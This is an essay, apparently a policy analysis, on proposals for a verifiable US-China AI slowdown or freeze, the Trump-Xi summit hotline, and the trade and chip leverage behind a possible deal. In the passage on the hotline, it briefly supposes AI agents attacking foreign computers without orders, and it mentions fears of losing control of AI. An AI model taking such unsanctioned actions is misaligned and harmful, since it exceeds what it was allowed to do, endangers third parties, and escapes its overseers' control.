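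Lifland's pause would risk some of the lead for a chance at a much longer slowdown. With a seven-month lead, a three-month pause would leave four months if China refused. Washington might find it hard to restart quickly, or China might negotiate slowly while its companies caught up. A fixed end date would reduce the second risk but put less pressure on China to agree to something lasting.

American voters might accept a slower pace. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The poll did not ask whether they would still want to slow down if China did not, and josefely argues that a one-sided slowdown would fail because China would not be slowing down too.

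### Would a larger lead bring China to the table?

Anthropic's 2028 paper says a lead of 12 to 24 months would help in engaging Chinese experts on AI safety. The argument is that a country has more to gain from ending a race it cannot win. The leader could also spend more time on talks without falling behind.

Amodei's critics think his way of getting the lead makes talks with China harder. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei's recommendations inflame tensions with the country America most needs to work with on catastrophic risks. Shultz also thinks Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about loss of control. When Amodei repeated his exception for biological weapons to CBS News, saying that "even the Chinese don't want that", Shultz objected to the "even". The Cairo Review argues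 more broadly that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI have impeded an international safety framework, and Transformer makes a similar claim about talk of a race.

Chinese state media did react badly. Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, published criticism that called the September essay "hostile" and "groundless", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). State newspapers often attack American companies, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept. A more serious danger is that a large lead provokes an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

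The terms of a deal may matter more than the tone. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. An equal slowdown could unintentionally keep it there. If China is seven months behind and both countries halve their speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but China needs 14 months to reach America's present level.

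The United States and China could agree on a ceiling, a level of AI that neither would build beyond. China could catch up to that level while American companies waited, so the coalition would still get time for safety but would lose its lead. Chinese leaders would presumably prefer a ceiling, whereas Amodei wants pacing to preserve "the United States' lead in AI". A compromise might let China narrow the gap without closing it.

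Salib proposes that Washington prepare to restrict trade with China to make it agree to a mutual slowdown. The lead would then be only one source of pressure, which makes sense if it lasts only months. But the plan could backfire, since China can restrict trade too. In June Bessent was already warning that the United States would retaliate against attempts to "weaponise supply chains".

Amodei would pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He therefore asks China to slow down without offering it the chips it most wants. China might still agree if its leaders feared losing control of AI as much as he does, and some Chinese officials and scientists have expressed such fears. Otherwise the coalition would probably have to offer something else, such as access to finished AI products or a guarantee not to use its lead to disarm China.

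### The Washington summit

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's September essay. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists the AI steps that Amodei later applauded, including an incident hotline and encouragement of further cooperation. Chinese state media confirmed the hotline, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), which described the visit as marked "more by pomp than substance". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

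A hotline would be useful in an incident like the one at OpenAI. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers without orders, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But a hotline would not slow AI development, and it works only if a government admits what its companies have done.

The leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could cause confusion in later talks, because most researchers reserve the term for the much stronger systems that some of them want to limit. Xi also seemed more worried than Trump. He said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

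China agreed to something at the summit despite a hostile essay from an American chief executive. The summit is a poor test of whether denying China chips undermines cooperation, because the Trump administration had already loosened the chip controls. It is equally poor evidence that a large lead makes China willing to negotiate, since the lead was small and the result was modest.

A slowdown is a much bigger step than a hotline. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, under which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December Amodei said he would support a pause on frontier AI only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier he had called pausing "both infeasible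 and undesirable". He can hold both views if he expects China to refuse, but the condition at least gives negotiators a goal.

To verify a freeze, each government would have to know what the other's companies were doing with their chips. Inspectors could count the chips in large datacenters. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than judge whether each model is safe, and such limits would give inspectors something to measure. A rule against using a new model for research would be much harder to check from outside. China would probably have to let foreign evaluators work inside companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It would want the same access to Anthropic and OpenAI, while Amodei is urging both companies to guard their models more closely against Chinese theft.
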